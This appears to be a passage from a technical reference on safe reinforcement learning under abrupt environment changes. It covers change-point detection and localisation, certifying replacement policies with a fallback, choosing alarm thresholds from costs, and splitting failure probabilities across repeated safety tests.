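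So a confidence sequence can need fewer episodes than Hoeffding's fixed-sample test, even though it allows a check after every episode. Adapting to the small spread of the returns saves more episodes than allowing repeated checks adds.

### Testing a candidate while the fallback acts

These figures assume that the candidate produces the test episodes, so it must act before it is certified. If it earns 0.50 per episode, its total return over a 240-episode test is 24 units below the required level. Importance weighting avoids this loss but widens the range of the data. The sample size from Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the range, so a test with weighted returns between 0 and 10 needs about 15,000 episodes instead of 150. If jumps occur every 1,000 episodes on average, the environment will almost certainly change before such a test ends.

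Bounds that use the variance need far fewer episodes here, because most weighted returns are far below the maximum. If the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 1,400 episodes for the same margin.

As a compromise, the learner can let the candidate act in one episode in ten, chosen at random, and the fallback in the rest. Even if the candidate's return were always zero, the mean return would fall only from 0.60 to 0.54. The importance weights are at most 10, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to the weighted returns would again require 15,000 episodes. But if the learner tests only the episodes in which the candidate acted, the candidate needs 150 of them, or 1,500 episodes in total, to have a 50% chance of passing.

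### Estimating when the change happened

Discarding everything before the alarm also discards the episodes between the jump and the alarm, which come from the new regime. The running example has only about 14 of these, so keeping them would help little. They also come from the old policy, so using them to test the retrained policy requires importance weighting. Keeping them helps more when detection is slow or episodes are hard to collect, as with one episode per patient per day.

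To recover these episodes, the learner has to estimate when the change happened. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) constructs a confidence set for the change-point, using only data up to the alarm. This set is a list of possible dates that contains the true one with a stated probability, called its coverage. The method works with any detector that the user can run on simulated data.

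They first prove that some guarantees are impossible. Let T be the change-point and τ the episode of the alarm, and suppose the set contains only dates up to τ.

1. The set can contain T only if the alarm comes at T or later.
2. Data from before T are the same whether or not a change follows. The probability of no alarm before T is therefore the same as in an environment that never changes.
3. If the set has coverage of at least 1 − α for every T, this probability must be at least 1 − α for every T, however late.
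4. In an environment that never changes, the detector must then stay silent for ever with probability at least 1 − α.

A detector with a finite ARL is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so no such set can have guaranteed unconditional coverage. If the ARL is exactly 1,000, for example, the chance of reaching episode 201 without a false alarm is about 82 percent, which is also the upper limit on coverage of a jump at that episode. For a jump at episode 2,001, the limit is about 14 percent.

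Saha and Ramdas therefore aim for conditional coverage:

P(T is in the set | τ ≥ T) ≥ 1 − α.

The set only has to contain the true date in runs where the alarm comes after the change.

### Ruling out dates one at a time

The construction tests every date t up to the alarm as a possible change-point and keeps the dates that survive. When both distributions are known, there are two kinds of evidence against t:

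- Returns just before t look new, which suggests that the change came earlier. The test measures this by the largest product of f1/f0 over any run of returns ending at t − 1.
- Returns from t onwards look old, which suggests that the change came later. The measure is the largest product of f0/f1 over any run starting at t.

The larger of the two is M_t, and the set keeps t if

M_t < 2/(α × r_t),

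where r_t is an estimate of the probability that the detector reaches t without an alarm when nothing changes. The user can estimate it by running the detector on simulated data from the old regime.

The factor of 2 accounts for the two ways of wrongly rejecting the true date. The factor r_t is needed because the guarantee covers only runs that reach the change-point without an alarm. If half the runs have a false alarm before t, a 5 percent error rate over all runs could be 10 percent among the rest, so the test has to be twice as strict.

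In the running example with α = 0.05, the threshold is about 3.7 on the logarithmic scale. After the jump, the evidence grows by 0.5 per episode, so it reaches the threshold in about seven episodes. The learner can therefore rule out only the dates in the second half of the detection delay. Of the 14 episodes between the jump and the alarm, only the last six or seven are clearly from the new regime.

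When the data's distributions are unknown, e-processes replace the likelihood ratios. The new regime can then be almost anything, but estimating r_t still requires either a known old regime or a worst-case version of it. If the detector's PFA is at most δ, the user can leave out r_t, and the set has unconditional coverage of at least 1 − α − δ.

The simulations used normally distributed data whose mean rose by one standard deviation, the same size of change as in the running example. The table gives averages over 500 runs, with the change at observation 500. Coverage and the other figures exclude runs with a false alarm before the change.

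| What the method knew | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Dates in the set | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both means | 90% | 94% | 12 | 13 |
| The old mean and a minimum for the new one | 92.5% | 97% | 16 | 14 |
| Only a range for each mean | 90% | 98% | 24 | 24 |

Each set contains about as many dates as there are observations in the delay, so the sets narrow the date down to a couple of dozen observations at most. When both distributions were known, a version that sets its threshold by simulation came closer to the target, with 91 percent coverage and about nine dates per set.

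A comparison with a method Yanhong Wu published in 2007 used changes about half as large. Among runs with a true alarm, Wu's method covered the true date in 77 to 84 percent, against a target of 90 percent, and the new sets covered it in 90 to 92 percent. But when the change came at observation 500, the new sets' coverage over all runs was only 51 to 55 percent, because the detector had already raised a false alarm in about 40 percent of runs.

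### Using data from before the alarm

Saha and Ramdas warn against running a safety test on the episodes after the last date in the set. Both the start and the end of that stretch depend on the returns, so an ordinary confidence interval doesn't have its stated coverage.

For each surviving date t, their alternative calculates a confidence sequence for the new mean at level 1 − η × r_t, using the data from t to the alarm, and then takes the union of these sequences. If the true change date is among the surviving dates, the union includes the interval that starts there. The union contains the true new mean with conditional probability at least 1 − α − η.

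These intervals are wide. In one simulation, the mean rose from 0 to 1, and the new mean was assumed to be at least 0.75. The average interval ran from 0.76 to 2.13. In the running example, this would put the old policy's new mean return between about 0.27 and 0.55. The upper figure comes mostly from the assumption that the mean fell by at least 0.15. Similarly, when the simulation assumed a new mean of at least 0.9, the average interval started at 0.90.

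The intervals contained the true mean in 98 to 99 percent of the runs with a true alarm, above the target of 85 percent. An earlier method by Wu gave intervals about a third as long but contained the mean only 76 to 79 percent of the time.

In a follow-up, *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove the need to describe either regime by assuming only that the order of observations within each regime carries no information. To test whether a date is too late, they work backwards from the observation before it, ranking each observation among those already examined. If all the observations before the date come from the old regime, every rank is equally likely. If some come from the new regime, the ranks show a pattern, and a gambler who bets on it makes money. The method rules out the date once the gambler's wealth is high enough.

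Saha and Ramdas suggest retraining a system for its new conditions on the data after the last surviving date. This also suits a safety-checked learner. Its training data needn't be an ordinary sample, because a separate safety test will check the resulting policy. The learner can train on the recovered episodes and save the episodes after the alarm for that test.

### Conditional coverage and safety claims

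The coverage guarantee holds only if the alarm is true, and a learner has no way to check that at the time. Suppose a certificate relies on a confidence set that fails in at most 5 percent of runs with a true alarm. With an ARL of 1,000 and a jump after episode 200, 18 percent of runs have a false alarm first, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The overall failure probability could be as high as 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.05, or about 22 percent, and this bound rises the later the jump comes.

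A detector that limits its PFA to 5 percent keeps this bound near 10 percent no matter how late the jump comes, but it detects late jumps more slowly. A test on fresh episodes is valid after both true and false alarms, so it needs no allowance for false alarms. In the running example, this advantage is well worth giving up 14 episodes.

### Recovering from a hidden fault with a few probes

A robot that needs to start a new task soon may not have time for hundreds of test episodes. Nguyen and Huynh propose Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport (EG-MPT), which needs only a few short trials but relies on stronger assumptions. The method is for faults in actuators that the current task does not use. It assumes that at most one actuator is faulty and that the fault multiplies the actuator's output by an unknown factor between 0 and 1.

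1. **Diagnose.** EG-MPT runs the short diagnostic trials described earlier, called pulses, and after each one updates the probability that each actuator is faulty. It chooses the next pulse by how much it should reduce the expected harm to future tasks, relative to its cost.
2. **Estimate the damage.** The size of the response also indicates how much strength remains. EG-MPT uses this information only when the response fits a fault better than a healthy actuator. This rule is the "evidence gate", which stops noise from a healthy actuator from producing a confident estimate of damage.
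3. **Recover.** After an alarm, up to two further trials refine the estimate in the standard set-up. EG-MPT then multiplies the commands to the actuator by E[G]/E[G²], where G is its uncertain strength. If the strength is known to be 0.35, the factor is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. If it could equally well be 0.2 or 0.5, the factor is a more cautious 2.4.
4. **Certify or abstain.** A group of learned models predicts the corrected policy's return on each possible task, taking into account the remaining uncertainty about the fault. If the lower bound reaches the required level, the policy goes into service. Otherwise the fallback acts.

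The lower bound is

L = μ − σ × √((1 − α)/α),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted returns. At α = 0.10, L is three standard deviations below the mean. With a predicted mean of 0.95 and a required level of 0.85, the policy is deployed if the standard deviation is 0.02 but not if it is 0.04. The bound follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

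In the main experiment, Nguyen and Huynh reduced one idle actuator to 35 percent of its strength in four out of five trials. They compared EG-MPT with seven other ways of choosing pulses, all with the same budget, certificate rule and fallback. A return of 1 means the robot followed its target movement perfectly.

| Simulated robot | Faults detected by EG-MPT | Highest rate among the others | Return with EG-MPT | Highest return among the others |
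|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |

EG-MPT had the highest return on four of the six robots. But a method can miss most faults and still have a high return. On the humanoid, one method detected only 1.5 percent of faults and scored 0.992. EG-MPT's benefit was clearest when evidence was scarce. With no recovery trials, its average return on four of the robots was 0.906, and no other method exceeded 0.770.

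### How often the certificates failed

A violation occurs when a deployed policy's return is below its certified lower bound. At α = 0.10, this should happen in at most 10 percent of cases.

| Experiment | Violations | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the simulated robots, EG-MPT | 15.4% | not given |
| Two-legged walkers with unfamiliar fault strengths, EG-MPT | 26.7% | 63.7% |
| The same walkers, EG-MPT without the evidence gate | 29.3% | 15.3% |

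The first figure is about one and a half times the nominal level, although it is the lowest of the eight methods' rates, which ranged up to 21.1 percent. The second is more than two and a half times the nominal level, even though EG-MPT sent almost two-thirds of the tasks to the fallback. The gate mainly made EG-MPT abstain about four times as often, and reduced violations only slightly. A return can violate the certified bound and still be above the required level of 0.85.

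These rates are worse than they look, because Cantelli's inequality gives very conservative bounds for most distributions. If the predicted returns were normal and correct, a bound three standard deviations below the mean would fail about once in 740 cases. Failure rates of 15 and 27 percent mean that the models often made wrong predictions with high confidence.

The certificate depends on the models because L bounds the return the models predict. An ordinary safety test uses returns the candidate earned, or reweighted returns from another policy. EG-MPT instead infers the return from a few pulses, a learned simulator and a list of possible faults. If two actuators fail together, or one responds late, the true fault isn't on the list. The method still divides all its probability among the listed faults, so it can assign a high probability to one that didn't occur.

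Nguyen and Huynh found such errors even for faults on the list. They calibrated the pulses on healthy actuators and on actuators at 35 percent strength. The response levelled off for more severe faults, and noise obscured milder ones. In a simulated power grid, the correction sometimes asked generators to change their output faster than they could. In an inventory task, where the fault was a supplier delivering only part of each order, EG-MPT approved a policy that wasn't ready in 4 to 8 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent or less for the best alternative. Nguyen and Huynh describe the certificates as "not formal closed-loop safety guarantees."

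EG-MPT is therefore more useful for finding a good candidate policy quickly than for certifying it. A learner could use EG-MPT's corrected policy as the candidate and then run a safety test on real returns.

### When an old regime seems to return

Sometimes the environment appears to return to an earlier regime, for example when a technician repairs the robot's arm. A learner that stores its old policies, as MBCD does, might also reuse an old certificate. The certificate is still valid if the earlier regime has really returned, so the learner needs evidence that it has.

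Such evidence takes few episodes to gather when only a few regimes are possible and the learner knows them all. Suppose the running example can only switch between its two regimes, and the learner runs the old policy for a trial period. The policy's returns average 0.70 in one regime and 0.50 in the other. Evidence of 20 to 1 then takes about log(20)/0.5, or six, episodes, while a reliable new certificate takes 45 or more. The chance of wrongly reusing the policy is at most 10 percent, with 5 percent from a faulty certificate and 5 percent from a mistaken regime.

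In this case the fallback earns 0.60 in both regimes, so the learner can't use the fallback's returns to tell them apart. It has to give the old policy a short trial or monitor another signal, such as the errors of a learned model.

If the list of regimes is open, the evidence is much weaker. The new environment may match the old one in every way the learner has checked and still differ in a way that matters to the old policy. For example, the repaired arm might move normally but fail under a heavy load. As with MBCD, a high score for the old model doesn't rule out such a difference.

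The old certificate's lower bound on the mean return was 0.667, so the policy still meets the requirement of 0.60 if its mean return has fallen by no more than 0.067. An engineer might be able to guarantee this from the specifications of a replacement part. Without such outside knowledge, the learner would need a new safety test, using new returns to show that the policy still earns at least 0.60. Reusing the policy would still save time, because the learner would not have to train another one and could use every new episode for the test.

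Reusing a certificate also keeps the total failure probability from growing, provided the regime is known for certain. The failure probabilities of separate certificates add up, but if one certificate with a 5 percent failure probability is used for twenty returns to the same regime, the total stays at 5 percent, because the policy either meets the requirement in that regime or doesn't. If the learner has to identify the regime at each return, the probabilities of misidentifying it do add up.

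## Setting the alarm threshold for the whole cycle

Detection, fallback and re-certification fit together into one procedure, and its main setting is the alarm threshold h, which balances false alarms against detection delay. (Calculations on the running example and other invented numbers are again this reference's own, and they assume normal returns unless the text says otherwise.)

### The procedure

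```
inputs: required level J, fallback policy, threshold h,
        failure probabilities δ_1, δ_2, ... for successive tests
start:  a certified policy that passed test 1; W = 0; j = 1

repeat for ever:
  RUN        act with the certified policy for one episode
  MONITOR    update W with that episode's return
  if W >= h:
    ALARM      withdraw the certificate, discard all earlier data
    FALL BACK  let the fallback policy act; start a second detector
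    repeat until a candidate passes:
      COLLECT  gather training episodes
      SEARCH   choose one candidate from the training episodes
      TEST     j = j + 1; gather fresh episodes and compute a
               lower bound that fails with probability at most δ_j
      if the second detector alarms at any point:
               discard the new data and return to COLLECT
      the candidate passes if the bound is at least J
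    DEPLOY     put the candidate in service; set W = 0
```

Every test uses up one of the failure probabilities, even if an alarm interrupts it. If the user has set aside a fixed number of these probabilities and they run out, the learner stays with the fallback.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Quality engineers have long set alarm thresholds by cost. According to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024), Duncan introduced the first cost model for a control chart in 1956, and Taylor was the first to apply the idea to CUSUM, in 1968.

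For a safety-checked learner, suppose that each segment lasts L episodes. Each episode of detection delay costs c_d, and each episode of needless fallback costs c_f. A false alarm leaves the fallback in charge for n episodes, the time it takes to certify a policy again. The delay is about h/D and the false-alarm rate is at most e^(−h) per episode, so the expected cost per segment is about

(h/D) × c_d + L × e^(−h) × n × c_f.

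As h rises, the first term grows at a rate of c_d/D and the second shrinks at a rate of L × e^(−h) × n × c_f. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, at

h = log(L × D × n × c_f/c_d).

In the running example, the certified policy earns 0.10 more per episode than the fallback before the jump and 0.10 less after it, so an episode of delay happens to lose as much as an episode spent on the fallback after a false alarm. With L = 2,000, D = 0.5 and n = 150 (the test episodes from the previous section), the threshold is about 11.9. This gives a delay of about 24 episodes and about 0.013 false alarms per segment, or one in 75 segments.

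If each episode of delay were ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 9.6. The delay would shorten only to about 19 episodes, and false alarms would become ten times as common.

The same logarithm appears in work on bandit problems. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) sets a CUSUM threshold proportional to log(T/N) for T rounds with N changes, where T/N is roughly the average segment length. In the paper's regret bound, a false alarm causes as much relearning as a real change because the learner restarts after either.

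A rough guess at the segment length is enough to set the threshold. *Piecewise-Stationary Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandit with Application to Joint Communications and Sensing* (Rezaei Balef and Maghsudi, 2023) sets the detector's false-alarm probability to N/T if the user knows the number of changes N, and to 1/T otherwise. With N = 10 changes in T = 20,000 episodes, the second setting is ten times stricter. In the running example, raising the threshold by log(10) would add about 5 episodes to the detection delay.

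Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, derive a similar trade-off for a controller that switches once between two known policies. They minimise a weighted sum of the expected time by which the switch is early and the expected time by which it is late, where each weight is the penalty per step for that error. The best rule for this approximate problem is again a threshold, but one that varies with the current state of the system. Their controller never switches back, so a false alarm reduces reward until the real change arrives, whereas in the safety-checked cycle it does so only until the next certificate.

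### How rough the formula is

The formula relies on several approximations:

- The delay of h/D ignores overshoot and assumes that the detector has the correct distributions for both regimes.
- The rate e^(−h) is an upper limit. For normal returns the true false-alarm rate is about a sixth of it, which would put the best threshold nearer 10 and the delay at about 20 episodes.
- The 150 episodes leave out the time needed to collect training data, and the formula assumes that the learner earns the fallback's return throughout the test.
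- The detector doesn't monitor the certified policy for the whole segment, because the fallback acts for part of it.

A moderate error in the threshold loses little return. If h exceeds the best threshold h* by x, the expected loss is (c_d/D) × (h* + x + e^(−x)). In the running example, this is about 2.6 units of return per segment at the best threshold, 2.8 if the threshold is too high by 2, and 3.5 if it is too low by 2. When in doubt, the higher threshold is therefore the safer choice.

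The detector's memory causes another error. Average run length is calculated for a detector that has just started, but a detector has usually accumulated some evidence by the time a real change occurs. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, compared a standard cost formula from 1986 with simulations of up to 100,000 cycles. For charts that track a weighted average of past data, the formula was off by up to 20 percent, and the error was generally largest for the charts with the longest memory. They write that the formula is also wrong for CUSUM and recommend simulation instead. A learner with a reasonable simulator of its returns can use the formula for a first guess at the threshold, then simulate the whole cycle at a few nearby values.

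### Why better signals and faster tests help more

The threshold depends on the costs only through their logarithm, whereas D divides the delay. Doubling D raises the threshold slightly, to 12.6, but cuts the delay from 24 episodes to about 13.

After every real change, the learner spends n episodes on the fallback while it certifies a new policy. In the running example this loses 150 × 0.10 = 15 units per segment, about six times as much as the delay and the false alarms together. The formula omits this loss because the choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

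| Improvement in the running example | Saving per segment |
|---|---|
| Correcting a threshold that is too low by 2 | 0.9 |
| Doubling D with a more informative signal | 1.2 |
| Halving the certification time | 7.6 |

*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) supports the case for better signals with an experiment on a simulated shop, where the distribution of customer demand changed at a random time. One strategy kept using the ordering policy that was best for the old demand until a detector raised an alarm. The other, the two-threshold strategy described earlier, switched to more informative orders as soon as it had some evidence of a change. Both used thresholds tuned for the lowest cost.

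With room for 20 items, the first strategy cost 4,980 on average and the second 4,579. An oracle given the change-point cost 4,057, so the informative orders removed 43 percent of the avoidable cost that remained after tuning. The most informative policy gave 8.45 units of evidence per step, compared with 2.56 for the ordinary one. With room for only 10 items, those figures were 1.72 and 1.17, and the informative orders removed 37 percent of the avoidable cost. For a safety-checked learner, such orders would count as probes and would need their own certificate.

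### The viability condition

The cycle can only work if segments last longer than the delay plus the certification time:

L > h/D + n.

If segments are shorter than the delay before a new policy is certified, the environment typically jumps again before any candidate can pass. Segments must be slightly longer than the delay for the cycle to be worthwhile, because the learner does worse than the fallback during the delay and needs enough good episodes afterwards to make up the loss. In the running example, the break-even segment length is just under 200 episodes. With segments of 2,000 episodes, the new policy is in service for about 91 percent of each.

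With a slower test, in which the candidate acts in only one episode in ten, certification takes 1,500 episodes and leaves the new policy fewer than 500 before the next jump. With importance-weighted returns and n near 15,000, the learner never leaves the fallback. Even if segment lengths varied at random around an average of 2,000, only about one segment in 1,800 would last long enough to complete the test. The user would do better to deploy the fallback permanently and not run the learner.

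*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) states a condition of this kind for a network of learners, such as regional recommender systems, that must agree on one best action. Its method, DRFC, compares the actions at regular intervals using only fresh data. Each segment must be long enough for one monitoring interval, two full rounds of comparisons, and the spread of the result through the network. One round isn't enough because the change may occur partway through it and mix data from two regimes. A safety test has the same problem, so a cautious user should allow time for two tests per segment.

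Peng's condition counts only changes that alter the best common action. If rewards rise in one region and fall by the same amount in another, DRFC keeps its choice. DARLING's separation assumption is stricter because it applies to every change in rewards or transitions. The viability condition for a safety-checked learner might be relaxed in the same way as Peng's. If the learner's detector ignores harmless changes, only the gaps between harmful ones have to be long.

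Tomashevskiy's method compares the sizes of changes instead of times. It tightens its constraints when the predicted change is larger than those the learner has recovered from. A learner could pass this check and still fail the viability condition if each change is small but the next one always arrives before the test ends.

### Dividing the failure probability

The separate guarantees combine into one for the whole run. Each change has a detection window, a number of episodes within which the alarm should sound. The combined guarantee can fail only if a test passes a bad policy or an alarm sounds after its window has closed. If neither happens, the acting policy outside the windows is either the fallback or one with a valid certificate for the current regime.

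The probability that at least one of these failures occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, even if the failures are related. False alarms don't count as failures because they only switch control to the fallback, though each one uses up another test.

Suppose the user allows a total failure probability of 5 percent over ten segments separated by nine jumps. One possible allocation follows.

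| Failure | Number of chances | Probability each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test passes a bad policy | 12 | 0.0025 | 0.030 |
| An alarm comes too late | 9 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Any of these | | | 0.048 |

Ten of the tests are for the ten segments, and two are spares for false alarms and for candidates that fail. If the learner needs more than twelve tests, it stays with the fallback, so the guarantee still holds.

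The stricter tests take longer. With Hoeffding's inequality and a margin of 0.10, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 doubles the test from 150 episodes to 300. The longer test raises the best threshold to 12.6 and the average delay to 25 episodes.

The detection window must be much longer than the average delay because the alarm must almost always come within it. Gerogiannis and colleagues put the same kind of limit on late alarms. In the running example, the evidence from the 80 episodes after a jump averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 9. The chance that it is still below 12.6 is about 0.001, so a window of 80 episodes meets the limit of 0.002.

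### An unlimited number of segments

When the total number of episodes T is known, the learner can plan for the worst case. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that there can be at most T restarts, so a confidence level T times stricter covers all of them. If the 0.03 for certificates were divided this way over 20,000 episodes, each test would need about 670 episodes.

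If the run has no fixed end, the learner can give test number j a failure probability of 0.03/(j × (j + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most 0.03 however many tests there are. Treating late alarms in the same way, with a total of 0.02, gives the following lengths in episodes.

| Number of the test or change | Test length | Detection window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 62 |
| 10 | 410 | 95 |
| 100 | 640 | 131 |
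| 1,000 | 870 | 168 |

Both lengths grow with the logarithm of the number of changes, so with segments of 2,000 episodes, the cycle stays viable for a very long time. The detection window in the guarantee gets longer, but the detector itself doesn't change.

Alternatively, the user can keep the tests short by accepting a fixed failure probability per segment. The two probabilities in the allocation above sum to 0.0045 per segment, so the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 segments could be as high as 99 percent.

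### What the combined guarantee promises

For the ten segments in the example, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 95 percent, the policy in service has a mean return of at least 0.60 in every episode outside the detection windows. A window opens at each jump that lowers the certified policy's mean return to 0.50 or less, and lasts at most 80 episodes. The nine windows cover at most 720 of the 20,000 episodes, and on average the alarm limits the total exposure to about 225 episodes.

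This guarantee holds only if the fallback meets the requirement in every regime, the environment stays fixed between jumps, and the detector has the right distribution for returns before the jump. The second detector must also be as fast as the first. Otherwise, if the environment jumps late in a test, a policy could enter service with a certificate from the old regime, and the alarm might come after the window had closed.

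The procedure doesn't make the learner safe inside the windows, and the argument about two environments with the same past shows that no other procedure based on past data could do so without further assumptions. The guarantee covers mean returns, so a single episode can still go badly. It also doesn't limit the time spent on the fallback, since some regimes may have no policy that can pass the test.

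### Small changes that break the requirement

The guarantee so far covers only large falls. A smaller fall can take the policy below the requirement without setting off the alarm. Suppose a policy earns 0.62 on average and has passed a very long test. A CUSUM test designed for a fall of 0.20 counts returns below 0.52 as evidence of a change. If the mean falls to 0.56, the policy fails the requirement of 0.60, but most returns still count as evidence against a change. At a threshold of 12.6, the alarm takes about 3,000 episodes on average, which is longer than the segment.

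Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that whenever an action's mean reward changes, it changes by at least 3ε, where the user knows ε. That may be reasonable when the aim is low regret, because a small change adds little regret per round. But a safety requirement can be violated by a small amount for an entire segment.

The remedy is to add a safety margin s to the test, where s is the smallest fall that the detector can find in an acceptable time. The test then requires a lower bound of at least 0.60 + s instead of 0.60. A fall smaller than s may go undetected, but the policy still earns at least 0.60 afterwards.

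The margin makes the test longer, because the retrained policy earns 0.70 and so exceeds the stricter level by only 0.10 − s. A smaller s shortens the test but lengthens the delay, because D is proportional to s². The table uses Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.0025 and recalculates the threshold for each row.

| Safety margin s | Delay for a fall of s | Test episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
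| 0.02 | 1,690 | 470 | 2,160 |
| 0.03 | 850 | 610 | 1,460 |
| 0.04 | 520 | 830 | 1,350 |
| 0.05 | 360 | 1,200 | 1,560 |
| 0.06 | 270 | 1,870 | 2,140 |

A margin of about 0.04 works best, leaving the new policy in service for about 650 of the 2,000 episodes. At 0.02 or 0.06, the cycle is no longer viable. These figures use the delays for the smallest drop in return that matters. Bounds that use the returns' small variance would make the tests much shorter.

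The detector must keep comparing returns with the level at which the policy passed its test. If it updates its baseline from recent returns, several small falls can add up to a large one without triggering an alarm. Two undetected falls of 0.03 would together exceed a margin of 0.04.

### Published guarantees for the whole cycle

A brief search, limited to preprints, found no theorem that covers the full cycle of detection, fallback and re-certification. The search did not specifically target work on constrained MDPs or e-processes, so one may exist.

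Mukherjee comes closest, but Mukherjee's safety constraint covers only the running total of rewards in a bandit problem, and after a restart the learner may try other actions without a safety test. Peng and Gerogiannis et al. both cover detection and relearning but limit only regret.

Other methods certify policies but don't protect against a jump. SPIN, by Chandak and colleagues, assumes smooth change. *SafeAdapt* (2026) lets a learner adapt to a new task while keeping its policy's parameters within a set certified as safe for the old task. This guarantees safety on the old task, but after a jump the learner needs a guarantee for the new one. The certified set may also contain no policy that performs well on either task.
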